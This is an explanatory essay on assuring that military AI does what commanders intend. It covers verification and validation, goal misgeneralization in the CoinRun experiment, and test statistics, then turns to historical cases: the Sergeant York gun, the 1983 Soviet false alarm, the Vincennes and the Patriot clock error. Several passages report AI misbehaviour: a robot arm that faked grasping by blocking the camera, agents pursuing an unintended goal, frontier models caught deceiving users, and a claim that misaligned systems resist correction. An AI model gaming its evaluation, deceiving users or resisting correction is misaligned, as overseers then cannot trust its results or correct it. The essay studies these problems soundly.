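# Speed and safety in military AI: fast fielding and the problem of verifying that systems do what commanders intend

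## What it means for a military system to do what its commander intends

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, steer drones, sort intelligence and draft plans. A commander can brief, question and correct a person given such a job, but with a machine must depend on assurance, which is evidence that justifies confidence in how the system will behave in stated conditions. Gathering that evidence takes time, and a force that fears falling behind its rivals may not want to wait. The US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 ranks moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", as quoted in *Off Target* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS uses "alignment" to mean that an AI system pursues the objectives its users intend.

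### One order, four stages

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. It guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* gives the example of destroying the enemy radar equipment at Objective Bravo to prevent early detection of the coalition air attacks that follow. A lieutenant who reaches Bravo and finds that the radar has moved to the next hill knows to destroy it there, because the statement includes the reason for destroying it.

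Suppose the commander gives the job to an armed drone that flies itself. The commander starts with an intent (the aircraft arrive unseen). Engineers or operators turn that intent into a specification, the written requirement, objective or instruction that stands in for it inside the system. The drone's behaviour then brings about an outcome. Intent-outcome alignment is the match between what the commander wanted and what the drone's behaviour brings about, and it can break at any step from intent to outcome.

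The step from intent to specification is the easiest to overlook. The Modern War Institute at West Point says unmanned systems still need a rigid mission plan and cannot change their tasks without explicit human input. It proposes giving them a machine-readable version of commander's intent. People also currently have to program intent into planning software by hand, according to Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), who tested whether a tool could understand a freely written intent. So somebody writes down a radar signature, a deadline and a search box around Bravo. If the enemy has a second radar just outside the box, the drone can follow every instruction and the aircraft will still be seen.

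Human subordinates use experience to fill such gaps. The Marine Corps University's *2-29 The Cmdr's Intent*, a slide from a planning course, explains that the length and detail of an intent depend on how long the commander has worked with subordinates and staff, and on their collective operational experience. A drone has neither that working history nor that experience, so whatever the commander leaves unsaid is missing unless an engineer thought to add it.

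At the next step, the drone may fail to follow a correct specification, for example by hitting a decoy or flying past a radar under camouflage netting. Even correct behaviour can lead to a bad outcome. The drone may destroy the right radar an hour early and so warn the defenders, the enemy crew may switch on a spare, or a tired operator may load yesterday's coordinates.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. It can catch the drone that hits decoys, but not the missing second radar, because that error is in the specification itself. A drone could therefore pass verification and still fail to do what the commander intended. Catching that error requires validation, which checks that the specification, and the system built to it, serve the real purpose. A validator has to go back to the intent and ask what else around Bravo could detect an approaching aircraft.

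The problems of the early strike, the spare radar and the tired operator mostly appear when real crews use the system against someone who is trying to beat it. US law (published by GovInfo) defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users. For AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued by the Pentagon's operational test office, has testers evaluate the model, the system around it and the team of people and machine, including whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it.

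The term "validation" can mislead because machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean the examples they use to tune a model during training. A supplier who reports excellent validation results may be claiming only that the model did well on data much like its training data, not that anyone checked the specification against the commander's purpose.

### Weapons, advisers and general-purpose models

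The drone at Bravo is an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by a person. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) classifies such a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it.

The commander could instead have used a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. Such a system might search satellite images, mark a probable radar and send it to a staff officer for approval. How well the officer's review guards against the system's errors depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. An officer who approves whatever the system recommends adds little protection.

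The Department of Defense guidebook uses the term more broadly to mean a consistent tendency to overestimate or underestimate how dependable a machine is, and it warns that this bias can confound tests of people and AI working together. The warning seems right, because if officers in a trial reject good recommendations out of distrust, the trial will understate what the software can do. If they accept bad ones, a test of the software alone will overstate what the team can do.

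Wood, Robbins and colleagues (*Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026) argue that critics should stop treating military AI systems as one thing, since an objection to one type often does not apply to another. Automation bias, for example, is a common objection to decision-support systems. It applies much less to an unsupervised weapon, where the question is what the weapon does by itself.

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, make it harder to define what a system should do because the same model can do many jobs. CNAS lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning among their possible uses. A staff officer may specify one of these jobs in only a paragraph of ordinary English, which is easy to write but makes it harder to verify that the model complied. Developers have also caught some of these models deceiving their users.

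### Why nobody can read a neural network

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule. If the drone's code classifies a signal as hostile when its frequency and pulse rate fall between certain values, a reviewer can find that line, check whether the values are right, and test signals just above and below them. The Department of Defense guidebook treats AI built from hand-written rules as "just software" for testing purposes. Such software is not necessarily easy to test, but methods for testing it exist.

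Most of the systems at issue here are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules. Developers show the network many examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, whenever it gives a wrong answer. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and CNAS puts the largest networks in the trillions. Because what the network has learned about radars is spread across these numbers, a single parameter generally has no meaning that a reviewer could check against the specification, and reading all of them would not show what the drone will do at Bravo.

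Testing from the outside is also hard. Small changes in the input can change the output, so a correct answer on one photograph is weak evidence that the system will be right about a slightly different one. Training also involves chance. The same training data can yield different models on different runs, and the Department of Defense manual tells testers to allow for this. The guidebook recommends supplementing testing with formal methods, which use mathematical proof in place of trials. But testers mostly have to run the system many times and draw conclusions from what they observe.

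### Failing at the right task, succeeding at the wrong one

A drone sent to destroy a radar can fail because it is unreliable, meaning that it looks for the radar but misses it, or because it is misaligned, meaning that its training taught it to look for something else, which it then competently finds and destroys. The two failures may look the same to the commander, but they need different remedies.

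An experiment with a video game demonstrates the difference clearly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever actions earn a reward. In the game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

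The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" produced the same score in every training level, so training did not favour either, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The researchers call the coin the intended objective and the right-hand end the behavioural objective. They counted agents that died or got stuck on the way separately, as capability failures.

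Test scores can hide this sort of failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A dummy that made random rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. Without the dummy for comparison, a tester could have concluded that the agent had the right goal and needed more training.

Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the results by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which coincidence to break because they had created it. If every radar in a drone's training photographs stood beside the same model of generator truck, the drone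 might learn to find the truck instead, and its developers would have to notice the coincidence before they could fix the problem.

Sometimes it is unclear what the right answer would have been. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nobody had specified whether colour or shape mattered, because training never required the agent to choose between them.

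A system can also learn the wrong thing because its specification is poor. CNAS describes a robot arm that developers trained to grasp objects, with people judging its attempts through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping. The specification did not match the developers' intent because it rewarded the appearance of grasping. In the coin experiment, the mismatch was between specification and behaviour, which verification is supposed to catch, but it would have gone unnoticed if the testers had drawn their levels from the same set as the training levels. Verification covers only the tested conditions, meaning the range of uses, environments and opponents included in the tests.

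CNAS argues that greater capability can make misalignment worse, which seems plausible, since a drone with better vision would hit more generator trucks. It also argues that misalignment can be invisible during development, and the coin experiment illustrates this well. CNAS further argues that a misaligned system's errors are more likely to compound, and that such a system is more likely to counteract attempts at correction. The coin agent doesn't support this, because it only runs to the wall and stays there. The case for resistance to correction has to rest on evidence from much more capable models.

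### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers have flown the drone against radars 300 times and it has never failed. How much confidence does that justify? Surgeons face the same question when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that they use a rule from the statistician Hanley.

The derivation is short. Let p be the unknown probability that the drone fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record very unlikely, so we look for the value of p at which the chance of a clean record has dropped to 5%:

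(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the claimed rate requires ten times as many trials. A drone that fails once in 500 flights would get through 300 flights without a failure more than half the time, so a clean record doesn't show that the failure rate is zero.

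Testers who plan for 300 flights may need more, even if the drone meets the requirement. A drone that fails once in 200 flights has half the failure rate that a 1% requirement allows, yet it has only about a 22% chance of completing 300 flights without a failure. After one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of flights, so the testers need roughly 470 flights to support the same claim. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore sets out a way to choose the number of trials that limits both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one.

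All of this rests on two assumptions: that the trials are independent, and that the test conditions are like those of use.

Test results are not independent when failures come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why they might. The inputs that cause a program to fail tend to lie close together, so a system whose inputs stay in that region fails repeatedly. One failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make the next more likely, or conditions can grow steadily more stressful, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. If the 300 flights took place over ten days, 30 a day, and each day's conditions determined the result of all 30, the testers would have ten independent trials instead of 300, and the upper bound would rise to about 26%.

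That is an extreme case, and Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence sometimes still supports a cautious claim. They also find, surprisingly, that in some scenarios a run without failures justifies less confidence than a run with a few.

The second assumption is that the mix of conditions in the tests matches the mix in use, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. Suppose 270 of the flights took place in clear conditions and 30 under radio jamming. Thirty flights without a failure show only that the failure rate under jamming is below about 10%. If half of all wartime flights meet jamming, the overall failure rate could be close to 5% and still be consistent with the test record at the same level of confidence. Testers can correct for a known mismatch if someone can supply the expected frequency of each class of conditions in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational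 Design Domains* describes sorting the test cases into such classes and re-weighting the results by those frequencies.

In war, the enemy strongly influences the conditions in which a system is used. An opponent who discovers that a drone handles jamming badly will jam it, and one who finds a decoy that works will use more of them. Conditions therefore shift towards those the system handles worst, and failures happen together. Testers can prepare for some of this. The Department of Defense manual calls for independent test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data, and for measures of how closely the test data resemble the real operating environment. Those measures are only as good as the testers' guess about what that environment will be.

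The drone will also change, because developers often retrain models. Strictly speaking, the 300 flights are evidence only about the version that flew them. Salako and Zhao point to earlier work on carrying confidence over from one version or setting to another, but doing so requires separate evidence that the system is no more likely to fail in the new one than in the old.

More trials will not reveal a failure if they all leave out the conditions that cause it. If a coin-running agent completed 3,000 levels without a failure, each with the coin at the right-hand end, the rule would support a claim that its failure rate is below 0.1%, but only for levels of that kind. In the test reported in *CoinRun*, the agent that had learned to go right missed the coin in about 41% of levels.

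## Automated weapons and warning systems of the Cold War, 1977–1988

Programmers wrote the rules that military computers followed in the 1970s and 1980s, so a reviewer could in principle read them. Even so, the US Army ordered 146 anti-aircraft guns that met most of their specifications but could not provide effective air defense.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York, also called the Division Air Defense gun or DIVAD, was an armoured vehicle with a crew of three, radar and two computer-controlled 40-mm guns. The Army wanted it to protect front-line troops from helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 for $4.04 billion, according to *Sergeant York* (1986), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

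The programme began in February 1977, and the Army gave itself about six and a half years to get the gun into service. Seven other large Army weapons of the period took an average of nearly 12 years. To save time, the Army overlapped stages that normally follow one another, a practice known as concurrency. Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics would build competing prototypes over 29 months. The Army supervised them only by reading their reports and holding a two-day review with each firm every quarter. It set 12 firm requirements and let the firms trade away any of 43 others to cut costs (Ford gave up night vision). Production would start while the winner was still correcting faults. The Army left tests of durability, cold-weather operation and electromagnetic interference until after production had started, along with any full trial of whether ordinary soldiers could operate and maintain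 the gun.

The Army knew that this was risky and took precautions. Both firms had to use proven components on an existing tank chassis, and the winner had to correct design faults at its own expense. The contract also fixed prices for the first three annual batches. These measures held costs down, mostly because of the fixed prices, according to GAO. But the Army had to exercise each option to buy by a set date, however well the gun worked by then, so an official who waited for better test results risked losing a good price.

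The prototypes that arrived in 1980 were so immature that the Army cancelled a 30-day demonstration. Ford won the contract in May 1981. A "check test" that winter was supposed to confirm that Ford had fixed the faults found in the competition, but it did not show that all of them had been fixed. GAO warned in *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress* (1982) that nobody could yet reliably assess the gun's potential. The Army ordered the first batch three months later anyway, on the grounds that the gun met most of its requirements and was making progress.

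The Army had also planned a seven-month test of reliability and durability. After three attempts to show that the prototype was ready for production, the Army's test agencies judged it unfit for testing and stopped. Ford and the Army's project manager, who had the most to lose from a bad result, then directed some reliability tests themselves. *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983), another GAO report, called this a departure from normal procedure.

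Congress learned little about the gun's problems in testing. Connor (1984), a GAO official testifying to the Senate, described a reliability and durability test in which the gun should have fired 15,000 rounds and travelled 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds before time ran out, and it travelled less than 300 miles because its subsystems kept failing. The data sheet for Congress mentioned only that there had been fewer events than planned. It omitted the distance travelled and the breakdowns that had limited it.

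The first production gun arrived in March 1984. In July, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had the Army test three of the guns for five days in conditions closer to those in the field. The crews hit moving targets, but the gun had trouble keeping up with M60 tanks and performed poorly against jamming at longer ranges. The trials were too few to be conclusive. Weinberger postponed the third batch and ordered a longer series of tests, at a cost of $54 million according to Time.

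Those tests finally separated verification from validation. From December 1984 to May 1985, the Army measured production guns against the contract. The guns met or exceeded 141 of the 163 specifications tested, or 87%. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 missed specifications particularly significant. For example, the power subsystem that moved the turret and guns averaged 36 hours between failures, against a contract requirement of 260.

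From April to June 1985, soldiers used the gun in simulated combat. The Army would count it as effective if the force it protected lost 27 to 36% less to air attack than the same force protected by the older Vulcan gun. This was a sensible measure because it was based on the troops' survival rather than the gun's components. The enemy helicopters fired from beyond the gun's range, and the troops suffered heavy losses. Fixing the 22 failed specifications would not necessarily have prevented those losses. Ford's warranty did not cover the problem either, because it applied only to the contract's specifications under controlled conditions.

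The gun was also often out of action. The Army required it to be available 90% of the time, but it was available at most 64% of the time. Army evaluators estimated that the figure would have been 33% if they had counted time spent waiting for parts and paperwork.

In separate tests in New Mexico, crews fired live ammunition at remote-controlled aircraft. Ford announced that the gun had destroyed six of seven high-performance aircraft and all three helicopters. But John Krings, the Pentagon's new head of operational testing, acknowledged in a letter that the targets could neither manoeuvre nor hover, according to *Pentagon Office Questions Value of DIVAD Gun Tests* (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Representative Denny Smith, a critic of the gun, had counted far more than 18 passes by the targets on an Army videotape. If he was right, the gun brought down a target on fewer than half of the passes,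 whereas Ford's figures suggest nine in ten. Smith also objected to Ford employees being at the tests, but Krings replied that they had practically no opportunity to alter the data.

The Army's assessment of the simulated combat became more favourable as it moved up the hierarchy. The centre that ran the trials worried that the 51 trials were too few and too varied, so it gave more weight to the gun's roughly 1,200 opportunities to engage an aircraft, and concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's operational test agency went back to counting trials and discarded those in which it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat, which left an even smaller sample. It concluded that the gun met the criterion, though it recognised the criterion's limitations. In the final evaluation, the office of the Secretary of the Army found the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and left out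 the caveat.

The Pentagon objected to this account, saying that the first report was never meant to be final and that the last one drew on more and better analysis. That may be true, but Krings's office reviewed the same data and found that the gun did not adequately protect the troops and broke down too often to be suitable for combat. Weinberger accepted that view and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after 64 guns had been delivered.

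GAO's account of the tests includes no incident like the one in the well-known story, in which the gun's radar locked on to a latrine's exhaust fan.

### Was the hurry a mistake?

Weinberger disagreed, saying when he announced the cancellation that finishing all the tests before starting production was "a luxury of time" that the United States did not have, given the Soviet helicopters it faced. The Los Angeles Times quoted him in *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985) and put the money already spent at $1.8 billion.

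The strategy did not save much time, which weakens his argument. By 1985 the Army did not expect the gun to enter service before March 1987, about three and a half years late. That would still have been quicker than the average for the seven conventional programmes, but only because the Army had skipped almost all of an early development phase. Counting from the start of engineering development, the Sergeant York would have taken 9.3 years, while the others averaged 7.7. Some of the delay came directly from the shortcuts. The Army had so little test information that it could not justify its budget request for fiscal year 1981. It lost that year's purchase, and the restructuring that followed delayed the production decision by 18 months.

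The Multiple Launch Rocket System better supports the case for speed. The Army used a similar strategy for it and fielded it in just over six years, four months behind schedule. GAO notes that it was a simpler weapon, with no radar and no need to track moving targets. The Army had also scheduled a final operational test before full production. So the Army could field a weapon quickly and successfully when the technology was mature and testing was planned early enough to catch problems. With the Sergeant York, it had assumed that combining proven parts would produce a reliable gun, but integrating them turned out to be the main difficulty.

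### How Congress created the operational test office

Krings owed his independence to a law passed less than two years before the tests ended. Before the law, the Pentagon's head of testing reported to the under secretary who was also responsible for developing weapons. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (1983), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, quoted a congressional staffer who compared the department to students who write and grade their own exams. Reformers had been asking for an independent office since a government panel reviewed weapons buying in 1970.

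In June 1983 the US General Accounting Office (GAO) supported a bill to create an independent office for operational testing in the Defense Department. According to *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), testers lacked aerial targets and equipment to simulate enemy electronic warfare, so the department was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they would perform. GAO also worried that officials gave test results too little weight when a programme was a national priority or the threat seemed urgent.

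The Senate approved the office by 91 votes to 5 on 14 July, through an amendment from Senator David Pryor (Voteview). Senators may have been less enthusiastic than the margin suggests. A hostile editorial in Aviation Week (1983) said Senate leaders had accepted the idea as a compromise while trying to pass the defence budget before the summer recess and save funding for the MX nuclear missile.

*Public Law 98-94* (1983) made the director a civilian whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The president can dismiss the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director reports straight to the Secretary of Defense and is independent of everyone responsible for research and development. The main powers are these:

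- The services may not begin operational testing of a major programme until the director has approved the test plan, including its funding, in writing.
- The director may send observers to any operational test and see any record in the department that the work requires.
- After the tests, the director reports on whether they were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
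- Congress receives that report in exactly the form in which the Secretary received it. The Secretary may attach comments but may not change it.
- The department may not take a major programme beyond low-rate initial production until the Secretary and the relevant committees have the report.

The last of these powers is limited. The law requires a report on whether the weapon had proved effective, although GAO described it as requiring a report that it had. A Secretary who receives a damning report can still go ahead. The law also does not restrict low-rate production, even though the Sergeant York's three early options would have covered nearly half of the planned guns. GAO recommended checking accelerated programmes for major shortcomings before low-rate production began.

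The Sergeant York gun is better described as the new office's first famous case than as the reason Congress created the office. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says in its *Fact Sheet* that Congress acted because of the gun's embarrassing test failures and the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The dates only partly support this. By 1983 GAO had already criticised the gun's testing and the Army had abandoned the reliability test, so Congress had reason to be uneasy, but the failures that made the gun notorious came in 1985. Neither the Heritage paper nor GAO's summary of its testimony for the bill names the gun. The problem also extended well beyond it. GAO later found that the F/A-18 fighter, the B-1B bomber and two missile programmes had too little operational testing before production.

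The Los Angeles Times reported that the Pentagon had resisted the office and that the director's post stayed empty for many months. Critics argued that the office would have exposed the gun's faults sooner if it had started promptly. They were probably right, though the Army had placed its first two orders before the law took effect in November 1983.

An independent office also delays weapons that work, because they have to wait while testers confirm it, although the Heritage paper claimed that only weapons that do not work would be delayed. The objection that testing causes delay has persisted. In 1995 a House committee recommended abolishing the office, and Pryor (1995), in *Operational Test and Evaluation*, defended it in the Senate, citing former Defense Secretary Dick Cheney's view that independent testing had saved lives in the 1991 Gulf War. The office survived, though the Pentagon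 cut it sharply in 2025.

The Army was slow to change its testing habits after the Sergeant York. In 1988 GAO reviewed the system meant to replace it and said the Army needed to run more operational tests to learn how the replacement would work in a realistic environment.

### The Oko satellites and the false alarm of 1983

The testing law is dated 24 September 1983. Just after midnight Moscow time on 26 September, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and it soon reported four more.

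The officer on duty was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Oko early-warning satellites. These satellites followed long, elliptical orbits and viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle. The angle was meant to make the hot exhaust of a rising missile stand out against the blackness of space and to keep reflections off clouds and snow from triggering false detections.

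Only seven of the first 13 Soviet early-warning satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days, according to Pavel Podvig's history of the Russian early-warning system (2002). The Soviet Union still put the system on combat duty in 1982. The United States had had such satellites for more than a decade, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, especially because American Pershing II missiles were due to arrive in West Germany at the end of 1983. David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov for *The Dead Hand* (2009), portrays a system that went into service while engineers were still working on its faults. The evidence for a rush is thinner than in the American case. With no public Soviet counterpart to GAO's audits, it rests largely on what Petrov and a few others remembered years later.

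The usual explanation for the alarm is sunlight reflected off high clouds. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up so that the glare reached the sensor, and the software classified it as a series of launches. The designers had foreseen the problem of glare, but their remedy did not cover every position of the sun. A system can run for months without such an alignment occurring.

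Petrov's screens showed the warning at the highest level of reliability, but he had several reasons to doubt it. He had been trained to expect a first strike with a huge number of missiles, and an attack with five made no military sense. The operators who watched the satellite's visual images saw no missiles. Ground radars could detect a missile only after it rose above their horizon, and when enough time had passed they showed nothing. He also knew that the system was new and imperfect. He reported a false alarm to his superiors, and later said he had thought his chances of being right were about even.

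Most of those reasons came from outside the machine. An officer who knew less about its history, or who had seen it perform perfectly for ten years, might well have believed the display. The system's poor reputation helped protect its operators from automation bias, which is usually considered a weakness of the operators themselves.

Afterwards, Soviet engineers revised the software, and from 1984 satellites in geostationary orbit gave the warning centre a view from a second angle. Petrov said that his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to keep up his log.

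Petrov's job was to judge the warning and pass it on to commanders who had other sources, including the radars. He had no authority to launch a counterattack, though popular accounts often say he refused to launch one. A confirmed alarm would still have been extremely dangerous three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, but nobody can say what those commanders would have done, so another common claim, that he alone prevented a nuclear war, cannot be confirmed.

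### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles so a crew can track and engage many aircraft at once. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) uses the case to warn that fast adoption of military AI leaves too little time for training. She writes that Aegis misidentified the aircraft, but also that investigators found it had performed as designed. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only the second claim.

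Fogarty's team could compare the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. The tapes showed that the aircraft climbed steadily after taking off from Bandar Abbas, an airport Iran's military also used, and was above 12,000 feet when the ship fired. It was flying at about 380 knots, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. Several of the crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them and picking up speed. In the last minute they reported an altitude of around 7,800 feet.

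One source of the error was a military code that an operator reported and the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought he had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield after the airliner took off, and had picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Once someone had called the contact an F-14, others interpreted what they saw to fit, which the investigation called "scenario fulfillment". The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had received warnings of a possible attack. Only about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch.

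The display design made matters worse. Aegis had the correct information, but the large screens in front of the captain showed an aircraft's position and course without its altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, a crew member had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display, and a frightened crew could get this wrong.

The Navy began developing Aegis in 1969, nearly two decades before the accident, and commissioned its first Aegis cruiser in January 1983, so this was not a simple case of rushed fielding. The pressure that mattered was the captain's few minutes to decide, and a longer acquisition schedule would not have given him more time.

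Five months after the first Aegis cruiser entered service, GAO warned that there were too few aerial targets and electronic warfare simulators for realistic testing. The warning covered the whole department, so it is not evidence that the Aegis trials in particular were poor. Even with more targets, a trial that counts how many attacking drones a ship destroys would reward crews for shooting, and it could not reveal whether they would hold fire when a civilian aircraft flew towards them during a gun battle. To test that, the Navy would have to include an airliner in the trial, put the crew under similar stress, and score the crew and the machine together.

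That part of Kreps's argument holds, although her description of the failure as poor preparation for "degraded conditions" doesn't quite fit, since Aegis was working normally. The Vincennes case also complicates the idea of automation bias, because the crew overlooked correct information from Aegis rather than trusting a machine that was wrong. A test of Aegis alone would therefore have overstated how safe the ship was.

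Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed changes that would let the large screens show altitude beside an aircraft's symbol. The Navy also began a research programme on how crews make decisions under stress, which used simulated combat to study how people in a ship's control room judge ambiguous contacts.

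## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

Patriot, a longer-range air-defence system that the US Army developed in the same years as the Sergeant York, also did badly in its first operational tests. *Patriot PAC-2 Development and Deployment in the Gulf War* (Sherman, 2003), a case study based on interviews with five senior managers, reports that the Army had dropped a phase of testing to start production almost three years early. When soldiers tried the first production units in June 1983, the equipment broke down so often that the Army's test agency stopped the trials. The Army postponed deployment indefinitely while Raytheon, the manufacturer, corrected the faults. In new tests that ended in September 1984, Patriot was in working order more than 90% of the time, and the Army began sending it to Europe.

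Stopping the first tests delayed Patriot by about a year and made it much more reliable. But the Army had tested it as a defence against aircraft, and in its first war it was used against ballistic missiles.

### A new target at short notice

Patriot's designers expected it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They also expected each battery (one radar, a control station and eight launchers) to stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes both assumptions, neither of which held in the Gulf War.

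The Army had dropped defence against ballistic missiles from Patriot's requirements early in the programme, partly because of cost and technical difficulty, but returned to it in the mid-1980s. An upgrade called PAC-2 added a more powerful warhead, a faster fuze and new software so that Patriot could stop the Soviet SS-21 and SS-23, which flew at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second. When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the United States had three PAC-2 missiles, which it had set aside for operational tests it had not yet run.

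Iraq's missile was the Scud, an older Soviet design that American planners had discounted. Iraqi engineers had modified it to reach Israel, and their version flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second. The Army released new Patriot software adapted for the Scud early, while it was still running the final tests. Raytheon began building missiles around the clock on the basis of a phone call, weeks before it had a contract. By January 1991 the Army had 480 of them, according to an Army briefing cited by Hildreth (1992) in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a Congressional Research Service study. The Army also reported complete success in its engineering tests against missile targets.

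### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, which protected the nearby air base, did not fire at it. GAO examined the software and found that the battery's radar had been looking in the wrong place.

After a Patriot radar first detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next. It then processes radar returns only from that part of the sky, which engineers call the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a Scud and tracks it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time since the radar last detected it, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

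Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, as whole numbers, from the moment the crew switched the system on. To convert the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is a fraction that never ends (0.000110011001100…), much as one third never ends in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest. The lost part is about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, according to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*. Alpha Battery had been running for about 100 hours:

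100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO gives the time error as 0.3433 seconds and the shift of the range gate as 687 metres, which together imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. But GAO's text gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second, which would produce a shift of about 575 metres. GAO doesn't explain the difference, but the higher speed falls within the range that Sherman gives for Iraq's modified Scud, so whoever compiled the table may have used a better estimate. Either shift was far too large. The Patriot Project Office, which managed the system for the Army, told GAO that Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by 50%, which corresponds to about 137 metres in GAO's table.

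The computer scientist Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the truncation should have been harmless. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both clock readings are a third of a second slow, the error almost disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other.

According to Skeel, a wartime software change stopped the errors from cancelling. To cope with faster targets, programmers added a more accurate way of converting the clock time, but they did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. Suppose the radar detected a Scud exactly 100 hours after the crew switched the system on, and again one second later. The old conversion would put the first detection at 359,999.657 seconds, and the new one would put the second at 360,001. The calculated interval would be 1.343 seconds instead of one, so the radar would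 look too far along the Scud's path. If the program had used the old conversion for both detections, the interval would have been wrong by about a millionth of a second.

Skeel does not name his source for this, and GAO does not mention the incomplete change. But Skeel explains why a slow clock would matter at all, and GAO does not. If he is right, the hurry not only exposed an old weakness but made it worse, because Patriot could have tracked the Scud better with code that was equally inaccurate everywhere.

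### Two weeks of warning

Short trials could not have revealed the problem, however many the Army ran. After four hours the gate would have shifted by only about 10%, and Patriot would still have found its target. Running time was one of the test conditions, though probably few people saw it as one, because nobody expected a crew to leave the system on for four days.

The first warning came from Israeli commanders, who attached data recorders to their Patriots and found that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. The Patriot Project Office received this finding on 11 February. US commanders also had portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down, although a shutdown would also have reset the clock.

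Army officials thought Israel's use of the system was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run it for eight hours at a time. They still confirmed the problem and wrote a correction, which they released on 16 February, five days after the Israeli data arrived. But they did not work out how long a crew could safely leave the system on. The error grows in proportion to running time, so a 20% shift after eight hours becomes a 50% shift after 20 hours. Alpha Battery ran its system for 100 hours.

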